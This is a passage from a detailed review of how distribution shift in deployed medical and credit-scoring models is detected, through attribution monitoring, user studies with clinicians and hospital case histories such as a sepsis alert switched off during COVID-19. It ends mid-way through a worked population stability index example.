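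| Attribution monitoring | After computing the attributions | Misses changes in inputs the model wrongly ignores |
| Estimated accuracy | As soon as a batch is complete | Fails if the model's confidence is no longer justified |
| Outcome tracking | After the label delay | Slow where outcomes take months |

Only outcome tracking can reliably find a concept shift, for the reasons given in the previous section. The first three methods also can't distinguish a harmful shift from a harmless one. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring techniques, makes the same point about methods that only compare data distributions.

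Estimated accuracy is meant to fill this gap by using the model's own confidence. If a model makes three predictions with 90%, 80% and 70% confidence, it should be right about 80% of the time. This works if predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. After a rise in interest rates, more of the borrowers a credit model approves may default while its confidence stays the same, so the estimate won't change.

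Zafar and colleagues found weaknesses in several of these monitors. Besides the stable attribution rankings described earlier, they report that testing inputs one at a time missed a subtle change in age, even though the model's false positives had increased. They recommend auditing the model whenever any one of several monitors raises an alarm, which catches more shifts but also produces more false alarms. If each of the four conditions in their rule had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 19%.

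Google Cloud's current service monitors inputs, predictions and attributions, according to *Introduction to Model Monitoring*. AWS closed its monitoring service to new customers in July 2026. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* says the replacement tools also cover attribution drift, but it gives instructions only for monitoring inputs, accuracy, bias and system performance. The lack of instructions for attribution drift may reflect low demand or an unfinished guide, and it isn't evidence that attribution monitoring fails.

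Attributions could still help catch drift that one of the replacement tools would miss. By default, the tool raises an alert when more than 30% of the inputs have drifted, so a single broken input out of 20 would not trigger it, even if the model depended heavily on that input. An attribution monitor would give that input more weight than the other 19.

### Choices that affect the alarms

An engineer has to choose what to compare the new data with. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* offers either the training data or earlier data from the model's daily use. Comparing with recent data helps detect sudden faults but can miss a slow change. In the invented credit score, if average utilisation rises by one point a month, its average SHAP value rises by only 0.04 each month, but after a year it is 0.48 above a fixed reference. Hospital data also vary with the seasons,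 so comparing this January with last January may cause fewer false alarms than comparing it with July.

Larger batches make drift checks more reliable but take longer to collect. A lender with 100 applications a day needs ten days to collect the 1,000 cases that make an AUC of 0.55 meaningful. Google's service checks for drift every 24 hours by default and can do so every hour, but a small hospital might have only a few new patients between checks.

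The choice of SHAP values matters when inputs are correlated. Taly and Sato warn that tests on one attribution at a time can miss a change in correlation if the model is linear, while Mougan Navarro derives that SHAP values detect it. The findings differ because they assume the two different treatments of correlated inputs described earlier. If the calculation assumes independence, a new correlation between utilisation and missed payments leaves the distribution of each SHAP value in a linear credit score unchanged. If it accounts for correlations and re-estimates them from the new data, the SHAP values change, but changes in inputs that the model ignores can then trigger alarms too.

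Computing time depends heavily on the model. Calculating exact SHAP values for 20 inputs requires evaluating more than a million sets of inputs (2^20) per case, although a faster method exists for models built from decision trees. LIME took far longer than this faster method in Mougan Navarro's tests, because it fits a new model to every case. Zafar and colleagues left LIME out of their experiments because it samples at random, and they could not have told whether a change in its explanations came from drift or from the sampling. Google's service lets customers save money by analysing only a fraction of the cases. Analysing half of them roughly halves the cost, but increases the random error in the averages by about 40%.

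Retraining a model can change its attributions even when the data have not shifted. Suppose a lender records both the balance on a credit card and the share of its limit in use, and the two nearly always rise and fall together. One version of the lender's model may rely on the balance and the next on the share, even though their predictions are almost identical. As with the X-ray maps described earlier, the lender therefore needs to compute new reference attributions with the new model before switching the monitor back on.

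It can also add up the attributions of closely related inputs and monitor the total, which Google Cloud recommends for groups such as a loan's grade, subgrade and purpose. The total for the balance and the share would hardly change if the model switched from one to the other, but it would fall sharply if the bank stopped supplying both.

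## Whether people notice a failing model from its explanations

An attribution monitor compares thousands of explanations, but a clinician or loan officer usually reads one at a time while deciding a case. To notice a failing model, the person has to see that the explanation looks wrong and then blame the model. The largest clinical test made the first step easy by using deliberately faulty models and heat maps that showed the faults.

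### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran this experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. JAMA published it in December 2023, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes it. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause in each case.

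According to The Hospitalist, clinicians first judged two patients without help, then six with a model's predictions, and finally one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The model scored each of the three diagnoses from 0 to 100. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from a biased model for the other three.

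The trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah, lists three biases:

- The model gave a high score for heart failure to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- It gave a high score for pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over.
- It gave a high score for COPD to every patient whose X-ray the researchers had run through an image filter.

Each clinician encountered only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diagnoses were standard. Grad-CAM generated the heat maps, which appeared whenever a score was above 50.

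For the pneumonia bias, the researchers trained a model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, because bone density indicates a patient's age. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so any doctor had grounds to reject these maps. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered the fault obvious and expected participants to notice it.

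Without help, the clinicians made 73.0% of the judgments correctly. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't (the figures in the table are rounded). The difference is not significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A gain at the upper end would recover almost two thirds of the loss, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit. But heat maps also seemed to add about 1.5 points with the standard model. If heat maps had exposed the fault, they should have helped far more with the biased model.

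The average understates the effect of the bias because it covers three diagnoses, and the model was biased on only one. If clinicians did as well as before on the other two, their accuracy on the biased one fell by about 3 × 11.3 = 34 points. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have, as you would expect when a model gives too many high scores.

Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heat map and what it implies about the model. A doctor who sees highlighted collar bones might conclude that the prediction is worthless, or that the heat map is inaccurate and the prediction is fine. Both guesses are reasonable for someone new to the model, since heat maps are often imprecise.

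### How close this comes to a distribution shift

A distribution shift could easily produce the same situation. Suppose that most of a hospital's older patients with respiratory failure used to have pneumonia, and its model learned to use age as a shortcut. The hospital then opens a cardiac unit and admits many older patients with heart failure. The model now predicts pneumonia for patients who don't have it, and the screen looks the same as before.

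Still, Jabbour and colleagues did not test a shift over time. Clinicians saw three biased predictions in an online survey, from a model they had never used. On a ward, they might see dozens and notice that the model seems to diagnose pneumonia in every patient over 80. But if the model had worked well for two years, they might also have come to trust it and be slower to doubt it. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

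In one respect, the fault in this test was easier to notice than many real shifts, because the heat maps showed it, which they would not do after a pure concept shift.

The result seems to conflict with the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which wrong predictions barely affected primary care physicians. The physicians' low accuracy without help (11.5%) could explain some of the difference. The hospital clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points from 73%, a proportional loss of 15%. The same proportional loss would lower the physicians' accuracy by roughly two points or less. They saw only about 390 wrong predictions in total, too few to distinguish a loss that small from chance variation.

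The hospital clinicians' loss looks larger when it is measured against chance. They were answering yes-or-no questions, on which guessing would score 50%, so they lost about half of their advantage over chance. Guessing is nearly useless when there are hundreds of possible skin conditions, so a comparable loss for the physicians would be almost six points, which would probably have shown up. The physicians' low starting point may therefore explain all of the difference or only part of it. Either way, their small loss is weak evidence that doctors notice when a model is wrong.

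### Judging unfamiliar cases

Some experiments have tested people on cases unlike a model's training data. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) created such cases by training simple models on only part of a dataset. In two tasks, they trained the models only on older defendants and tested them on younger ones. In the third, they trained the models on long biographies and tested them on short ones.

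The table shows the percentage of correct answers from people working alone and from the model. The first two tasks have two possible answers and the third has five.

| Task | Unfamiliar cases | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant break the terms of release before trial? | Under 25 | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
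| Will a defendant reoffend within two years? | Under 26 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| What is this person's profession? | Under 281 characters | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

About 1,300 people recruited online took part in each task, and each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Some worked without help and some saw explanations only in training. The rest also saw the model's predictions during the test, with its most important inputs highlighted. Some of these participants had interactive explanations, which let them change a defendant's age, for example, and see whether the prediction changed.

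In the release task, participants who saw the model's predictions agreed with them less often for young defendants than for older ones, by roughly ten percentage points, and less often when the predictions were wrong. The same was true of participants who never saw the predictions, whose "agreement" means only that they happened to give the same answer as the model. Much of the drop for young defendants therefore probably came from people and the model judging them differently, rather than from people noticing the model's weakness. Participants who saw the predictions agreed with the wrong ones more often than those who worked without help, even on unfamiliar cases.

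The interactive explanations didn't help people reject wrong predictions or improve their accuracy, but in the two tasks about defendants they made people more likely to call the assistance useful. In the release task, participants with interactive explanations also named age and type of offence more often as important to their decisions, and previous convictions less often, although previous convictions predicted the outcome better. Liu and colleagues suspect that being able to experiment reinforced people's existing biases.

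In a pilot study, one participant used the interactive tool only for the first few cases to learn how the model decides, and said, "Once I get it in training, I don't need them when I predict." This is efficient when the model is stable, but if the model shifts, a user who has stopped looking at its explanations can't notice that they have changed.

Everyone who saw predictions in this study also saw explanations, so it can't isolate the effect of the explanations. The participants were not judges, and the tasks come from neither medicine nor finance. The study is still useful evidence that people can agree less with a model on unfamiliar cases without noticing anything wrong with it.

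People may rely more on a model when the data are unfamiliar to it. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports that Chiang and Yin found this in *You'd Better Stop!*, a 2021 study of reliance under covariate shift. One possible reason is that unfamiliar cases are often hard for people too. In the biography task, people agreed with the model slightly more on short texts than on long ones, although the difference was mostly not significant. Liu and colleagues suggest that people turned to the model because the short texts contained too little information. A doctor facing a new disease might rely on a model for the same reason, even though the model's training data are least relevant in that case.

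### Model builders looking for an unknown fault

Engineers have more time than clinicians and can examine a model before anyone uses it. Whether explanations help them depends a lot on whether they know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer checking a model meant to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. The model has instead learned to rely on a hospital's tag in the image, so it will fail at a hospital that doesn't use the tag. The engineer doesn't know that the tag matters.

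To create such faults, the researchers added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the same cue to other images changed its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. They then tried several kinds of explanation.

Heat maps usually highlighted the tag in test images that contained it. But they also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not rely on it, so an engineer could easily reject a sound model. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the methods, even for someone who knew about it. This is worrying for distribution shift because a new scanner that makes images slightly softer causes a change more like the blur than the tag.

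On images without the tag, heat maps from the faulty and sound models often looked quite different. That difference would help an engineer who had both models to compare, but an engineer checking a single model can only judge whether its maps look reasonable.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. Only some of the 200 knew about the possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

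| What participants saw | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned about the false cues and saw a ranking of named concepts, such as "stripes", rated the faulty model below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who had not been warned. In their table, though, unwarned participants who saw heat maps rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, whereas those who saw only predictions rated both the same. The heat maps seem to have raised some doubt, but a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from using the model.

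This helps explain why earlier results were more hopeful. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), by some of the same researchers, found that certain heat maps can reveal a model's reliance on a false cue, but the cue was known in advance. The snow in the husky and wolf experiment was also easy to recognise. A distribution shift usually involves something nobody has thought of, so the engineer is in the same position as the participants who were not warned.

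More recent work gives people a list of what the model uses across all cases. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science students took part in six debugging sessions. The models they examined detect concepts in an image and base the answer on them, and the students marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant. An engineer might, for example, remove "water" from a model meant to identify birds. This resembles how Caruana and colleagues' experts read their pneumonia model, and people don't have to guess a general rule from a few cases. But the students knew that their job was to find false cues, whereas a clinician with a patient waiting has a different job. A concept that was relevant last year may also have become misleading since.

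### Warnings, confidence scores and practice

If people rarely infer from an explanation that a case is too unlike the training data for the model to handle, the software could display this directly. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) tested a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a case resembles the training data. Their skin model labelled every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion, which shows why such a score is needed.

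In an online study, Park and colleagues showed 192 members of the public results from apps for skin cancer, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease, with and without the score. People trusted a result more when the score was high and less when it was low. The score had a similar but smaller effect on whether they would act on the result. So people do respond to a plain warning. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and the researchers measured whether people followed the score, which helps only if the score is right. They also didn't compare the score with an explanation.

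The score worked worst where users would need it most. The researchers set two detection methods to wrongly flag 5% of familiar cases. Both methods flagged at least 95% of the face photographs, which almost any user could tell were not moles. On another collection of mole photographs, the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%, but the methods flagged only 10% and 26% of the images. For lung sounds recorded with a different stethoscope, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 2.1%, and the methods flagged fewer than half of the recordings. In these cases, a user who had learned to trust unflagged results would be worse off than one who had never seen a score.

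The detectors did much better on movement data from healthy people imitating Parkinson's disease, flagging 98% or more of it. Hospitals therefore need to test a warning on realistic changes in their own data. COMPOSER goes further than a warning by giving the nurse an "indeterminate" result instead of a doubtful number.

Park and colleagues call their measure a confidence score, but a model's confidence usually means how likely it rates its answer to be correct. The two can easily differ. A model may have low confidence about a familiar kind of mole that lies on the border between two diagnoses, and high confidence about a photograph of a face. Google Research's *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* describes the ideal, in which uncertainty rises in proportion to any fall in accuracy when the inputs shift. Neither measure will help after a pure concept shift.

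Even an accurate confidence score may not keep people from relying on a failing model. *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) found that people followed wrong recommendations even when they had information that the system was unsure. Four kinds of information about the system all increased trust. A low score evidently doesn't deter users unless they know what to do about it, such as order another test.

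Another approach is to let users practise finding a model's mistakes. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Some first worked through eight practice reviews with the model's advice and an explanation from LIME, which highlighted the words that had influenced the advice. They corrected highlights that seemed wrong, decided whether the advice was right, and then got feedback on their answers.

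The practice made people rely less on the model overall, without making them better at telling when to rely on it. This may be because the advice was wrong in half of the practice reviews. He and colleagues suspect that seeing the model's weaknesses early led people to underestimate it. Lower reliance might protect a hospital after a shift, but it would waste good predictions until then. Practice with a realistic share of mistakes might work better, although people would need many more cases to see enough mistakes.

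### One case against a population

With all these methods, a person judges the model from the case in front of them, and a single case is usually weak evidence of a shift. Suppose a model lists age as the main reason for its prediction in 20% of patients, and a shift raises this to 30%. If a doctor sees one patient for whom the model lists age as the main reason, that observation is only 1.5 times as likely after the shift as before it.

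The next table shows how the doctor's estimate of the chance that the data have shifted should change, starting from 1%. It covers the case where the shift has in fact happened, patients are independent, and the doctor knows both percentages and sees exactly the expected number of such patients.

| Patients seen | Main reason is age | Times likelier with a shift | Chance of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
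| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 30 | 17 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 300 | More than a trillion | Almost 100% |

After ten patients, the doctor would be right to think that a shift is still very unlikely. After 1,000, a shift is practically certain, but few doctors would see that many patients before it did harm, and none would keep a tally of the model's reasons. If 100 doctors at a hospital each see ten patients, the hospital has enough evidence to detect the shift, although no single doctor has good grounds to suspect one. A program that pools their cases can use this evidence.

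With the right display, a person can also recognise a shift in the data. Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, note that automatic methods can detect a shift, and they design interfaces to help people understand its extent across a large set of images. A person who sees the old and new images side by side might recognise a different scanner at once, whereas a program could only report a change in the numbers. Someone reviewing the system would make this comparison, separately from the treatment of any one patient.

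A single case is much stronger evidence of a fault when the fault produces something that almost never happens otherwise. Suppose an explanation lists "heart rate 0" for a patient who is sitting up and talking. If this happens once in 100,000 cases normally and once in ten after a software fault, one example multiplies the odds of a fault by 10,000 and should raise a 1% suspicion to 99%. An explanation can therefore be valuable for catching gross data faults, if it shows the faulty input and someone reads it.

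The highlighted bones in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment should have been evidence of this kind. Its strength depends on how often a sound model's heat maps also highlight bone, which the clinicians had no way to know. Showing them a few heat maps from a well-tested model beforehand might have helped, but Jabbour and colleagues did not try this.

Clinicians can also compare each prediction with their own opinion, but this check can fail too. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, even though both often depend on the same X-ray. If a new machine produces an image that makes healthy tissue look diseased, the radiologist and the model may make the same mistake, and the radiologist will take the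 agreement as confirmation.

### The missing trial

None of these experiments measured detection delay, and there seems to be no published trial comparing it with and without explanations. Jabbour and colleagues measured diagnostic accuracy, Liu and colleagues accuracy and agreement, and Adebayo and colleagues willingness to recommend a model. These outcomes are related to noticing a failure, but they don't show whether explanations would help a hospital notice one sooner.

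Two other studies of explanations are even less relevant to this question. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but tested only cases where the advice was correct. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed studies of medical imaging, and the one they consider most rigorous randomly assigned 118 people to three kinds of explanation and compared how well people understood, trusted and liked them. Neither study included a model that got worse while people were using it.

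A suitable trial could use past cases, so it wouldn't need to put patients at risk. Researchers could give clinicians a long series of these cases over several weeks, with a model's predictions, and randomly assign each clinician to see explanations, warnings about unfamiliar cases or neither. At a point the clinicians couldn't predict, the cases would start coming from a different hospital or period. Clinicians could report at any time that something seemed wrong with the model, and would learn the true outcomes only after a realistic delay.

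Some clinicians in each group would have to get a series without any shift, to show how often each group raises false alarms. The researchers would also need to count reports by group as well as by individual, because a hospital may detect a shift early when complaints rise from two a week to ten, even if each doctor has only a faint suspicion.

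## How shifts were discovered in hospital and lending models in use

There is no trial of detection delay, so the best evidence comes from organisations whose data actually shifted. The table covers five shifts in three hospital models. "Live" means staff discovered the shift while the hospital was using the model, and "retrospective" means researchers found it later in old records.

| Model | What changed | What revealed it | How long it took | Did explanations help? | Live or retrospective |
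|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of operations | Researchers swapped two room labels | Attributions of the model's error | Not measured | Yes | Retrospective |
| Length of operations | A records fault left a field blank | Attributions of the model's error | At least two years | Yes | Retrospective |
| Length of operations | A heart procedure became faster | Attributions of the model's error | Not measured | Yes | Retrospective |
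| Emergency admissions | COVID-19 | Weekly attributions and patient statistics | Visible within weeks in old records | Partly | Retrospective |
| Sepsis alert | COVID-19 | Complaints from nurses | Three to four weeks | No sign that they did | Live |

Explanations helped only in the retrospective analyses. The one hospital that had to act at the time relied on its nurses.

### The length of operations

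In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) built a model that predicts how long an operation will take, which can help a hospital schedule its operating rooms. The model had 2,185 inputs, and the data covered 147,000 procedures at two large hospitals between June 2012 and May 2016. The researchers trained the model on the first year of data and ran it on the next three years as if the hospitals were using it.

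Researchers applied SHAP to the error of a model that predicts how long operations take, instead of to its predictions, to find out which inputs were making the predictions better or worse. For example, if operations in room 6 usually run long, the model might predict 100 minutes without the room number and 140 with it. If the operation takes 150 minutes, the room number reduces the squared error from 50² = 2,500 to 10² = 100, so its attribution is −2,400. But if a software fault swaps two room labels, an operation labelled "room 6" might take place in a room for short procedures and last only 90 minutes. The room number then raises the squared error from 100 to 2,500, and its attribution is +2,400. On a plot over time, an input's attribution stays below zero while the input is useful and rises above zero if it becomes misleading.

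Lundberg and colleagues deliberately introduced this fault by swapping the labels of rooms 6 and 13 two thirds of the way through the data. The plot for room 6 clearly jumped from negative to positive at that point. The model's overall error didn't reveal the swap, because the two rooms handled only a small fraction of the operations. If the rooms were equally busy, a program that counted operations per room would have missed it too. A program that tested all the inputs together might have detected the swap, since the rooms were probably used for different kinds of operation, but the researchers didn't try one.

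The plots also revealed two problems that nobody had deliberately introduced. Soon after the training year, the error due to the "general anaesthesia" input briefly spiked. Lundberg and colleagues checked the hospital's system and found that a broken link between two parts of the patient record had stopped the software from filling in the type of anaesthesia for some procedures. The fault was at least two years old by the time data collection ended, and the researchers had missed it when they cleaned the data. A running count of blank fields would probably have caught it in the first week.

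The other problem was a gradual concept shift. One input recorded whether the patient was having an atrial fibrillation ablation, which treats an irregular heartbeat by scarring tissue near the heart's pulmonary veins. Surgeons had traditionally burned this tissue point by point. During the three years, the hospital started using a balloon that freezes it, bought catheters that measure how firmly they press on the heart, and brought in specialised technicians who shortened the preparation. The procedure became much faster, but the model kept predicting the old durations, so the input that had once reduced its error began to increase it.

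Ordinary SHAP values would have missed this concept shift. Attributions of the model's error can reveal such a shift because they use the true outcome, but they can't be computed until the outcome is known. For an operation, the wait is only a few hours, so a hospital could update these plots every night.

The study doesn't show how well the plots would work as an alarm. With 2,185 inputs, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 109 by chance. The ablation trend was far too strong to be a false alarm (p = 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹), but Lundberg and colleagues did not set a threshold in advance or count false alarms. A table of average errors for each type of procedure should also have revealed the trend, but with SHAP plots nobody has to guess beforehand which inputs to tabulate.

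### Emergency admissions during COVID-19

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, tracked ordinary SHAP values, which don't require outcomes. Their model predicts at triage whether a patient in Southampton General Hospital's emergency department will need admission. They trained it on 40,309 visits from April 2019 onwards, and tested it on 37,367 later visits before Britain's first lockdown and 4,726 during it. The AUC fell from 0.856 on the pre-lockdown test visits to 0.826 on the lockdown visits.

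In the first weeks of March 2020, the patients and the model's attributions were already changing, but the weekly AUC was still within its normal range and dropped only later. Respiration rate, the way patients arrived and a detailed triage category had become more important to the predictions, while the general description of the patient's complaint and the number of existing illnesses had become less important.

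Duckworth and colleagues conclude that tracking SHAP values could signal the need to retrain a model before its performance drops significantly. This is plausible, but there were other early signs of the shift: fewer people were walking into the department, and patients were older and more likely to need admission. A dashboard of these figures would probably have raised an alarm at about the same time, and by March 2020 the staff would have known without any software that something had changed. The researchers argue that SHAP is better than monitoring the inputs because it measures how much a change affects the model's predictions, but they didn't compare how quickly the two methods detect a shift or how often they raise false alarms.

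The importance of respiration rate had also peaked once before, starting in December 2019, while the model was performing normally. Flu was probably the cause. An alarm for that peak might have helped a hospital prepare for flu, but it would have been a false alarm about the model's performance.

The attributions were more useful for understanding what had happened. At first the hospital's software had no category for COVID-19, so staff increasingly recorded vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and put specific symptoms, such as low blood oxygen, in the more detailed triage field. The model's predictions therefore depended less on the complaint field and more on the triage field. When the hospital later added a COVID-19 category, a model trained before the pandemic would have treated it as missing information. An engineer would have struggled to work this out from the fall in AUC alone.

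Duckworth and colleagues converted each patient's SHAP values into shares that add up to one, to allow for the rise in admissions. The weekly figures need careful reading because an input's share can rise even if the input itself has not changed. Suppose the average absolute SHAP values are 0.4 for the complaint, 0.2 for respiration rate and 0.4 for everything else, so respiration rate has a 20% share. If the complaint's SHAP value falls to 0.2 because staff record it less precisely, the total falls to 0.8 and respiration rate's share rises to 25%.

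The model's average precision rose during the pandemic, but only because a larger share of patients needed admission. At a threshold that caught 75% of admissions, it raised more false alarms about patients who went home. A hospital that tracked only precision would have thought the model was improving.

Duckworth and colleagues also suggest that if performance falls while the SHAP values stay stable, the cause must be concept drift. This is a useful clue but not proof, because a change in an input that the model wrongly ignores would produce the same pattern, as in the earlier example of self-employed borrowers. The researchers acknowledge that they can't formally detect concept drift.

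### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert system made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in their letter, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, that the system was raising false alerts because the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. The hospital's committee for clinical AI, which one of the letter's coauthors chairs, made the decision.

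The first signal came from nurses, who reported too many alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) report that the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. They checked the nurses' impression against records from 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. Each row of the table gives daily figures for the week starting on the date shown.

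| Days from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

The total number of alerts hardly changed at first because the hospitals were emptying, but the share of patients with an alert started rising earlier. A program tracking that share might have raised an alarm about a week before Michigan switched the model off. This estimate is rough because the figures combine 24 hospitals and the smaller ones varied a lot.

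The share of patients with alerts could have risen even if the model had not got worse, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. If none of the patients who stayed away would have had an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have raised the share to 14% without any change in the model or the other patients. The actual share was 21%, so the change in the mix of patients can explain part of the rise but not the roughly 400 extra alerts a day. Those could have been false alarms or correct warnings about seriously ill patients.

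Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so they can't say whether it fell. They say only that the increase in alerts could have resulted from dataset shift, a more cautious claim than Finlayson and colleagues make, although the two papers share an author. They add that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched, and that a response designed for bacterial sepsis may not suit COVID-19. Switching the alert off may therefore have been sensible even if its accuracy had not fallen.

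The alert may not have been very good before the pandemic either. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent evaluation in which the alert detected 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. When most alerts are already false, one more false alarm gives a nurse almost no evidence that the model has changed. A doubling of alerts per patient is much easier to notice, and complaints from several nurses in the same week are stronger evidence than any single case.

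Neither account describes explanations as playing any part in the discovery. They might not have helped much. If an alert had listed fever as its main reason, that would have been a correct description of the model, and the reason would have looked normal. But the likely cause of the fever had changed, which the nurses could judge because they knew about the pandemic, while the model had no information about it.

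### Changes that someone knew about in advance

Some shifts have a date that staff know beforehand. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, collect several:

- A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the data management software changed from one product to another. The new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently.
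- When American hospitals moved to a new system of diagnostic codes, about one in six categories of diagnosis became at least 20% more or less common at once. This comes from the insurance claims of more than 18 million adults.
- After new billing codes for sepsis came in, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold practically overnight, while recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell. Doctors had probably started giving the diagnosis to people who were less ill.

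In all of these cases, someone in the organisation knew when the change would happen. The IT department could have warned the people responsible for the models by email before the first bad prediction, which no statistical monitor can do. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals routinely flag any IT change that affects a model's inputs. A monitor is still useful afterwards, because you can know the date of a change without knowing which of a model's 2,000 inputs it will break.

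Other changes, such as a clinic's switch to a different pen for marking skin, have no known date because no IT department would record them. Surgeons often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and in one test of a commercial melanoma detector, these markings changed its specificity (the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared) by up to 40%. A heat map that highlighted the ink might help if someone looked at it and understood what it meant.

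### How long lenders wait for outcomes

Label delay largely determines how much an early signal is worth. The times below are typical, not fixed.

| Prediction | When the outcome becomes known |
|---|---|
| Length of an operation | When the patient leaves the operating room |
| Emergency admission | Usually the same day |
| Sepsis | Several days later |
| Card fraud | Minutes to months later |
| Loan default | Four months later at the earliest, often a year or more |

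Lenders commonly count a loan as defaulted when a payment is 90 days overdue. If the first payment is due after a month, even a borrower who never pays will not default for about four months. Most borrowers who default make some payments first, so lenders often wait a year or longer before they judge a model.

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and a shift raises the share that will default from 5% to 8%. If the lender discovers the shift after a year, it will have made 12,000 loans under the new conditions, with 360 extra defaults. At a loss of $6,000 each, these cost about $2.2 million. If it discovers the shift after a month and can correct the model at once, there will be only 30 extra defaults, costing $180,000. With savings this large, even a monitor with quite a few false alarms could be worth having.

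Lenders can identify some bad loans after only a month by counting missed first payments. But this signal can also fail. In 2020 many lenders let borrowers postpone payments, and American law generally required them to report an account as up to date if it had been up to date before the postponement. Government support also helped people keep paying. Arrears therefore fell during a recession, and a model that relied on them would have made borrowers look safer than they were likely to be once the help ended.

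In some fraud work, a bank can learn the outcome within a minute by texting the customer to ask whether a payment is genuine. Otherwise, it may learn of the fraud only when the customer reads a statement and disputes the charge, which can take weeks or months. Attributions are less useful where answers come quickly, because the bank can measure the model's errors directly.

A lender doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a shop rarely learns whether a blocked order was genuine. If a shift causes a credit model to reject good borrowers, tracking repayments may never reveal it. A change in the approval rate or the attributions could at least prompt someone to look at the rejected applications.

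### The population stability index

The usual early signal of a shift in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI), described earlier as a way to monitor single inputs. Lenders also apply it to the score itself, comparing current applicants' scores with those of applicants from when they built the model. With only two score bands, you can calculate the PSI by hand.

Suppose 80% of applicants used to be in the low-risk band and 20% in the high-risk band, and the split is now 60% to 40%. The index adds up one term for each band:

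low risk: (0.6 − 0.8) × ln(0.6/0.8) = 0.0575

high risk: (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.1386

PSI = 0.0575 + 0.1386 = 0.196

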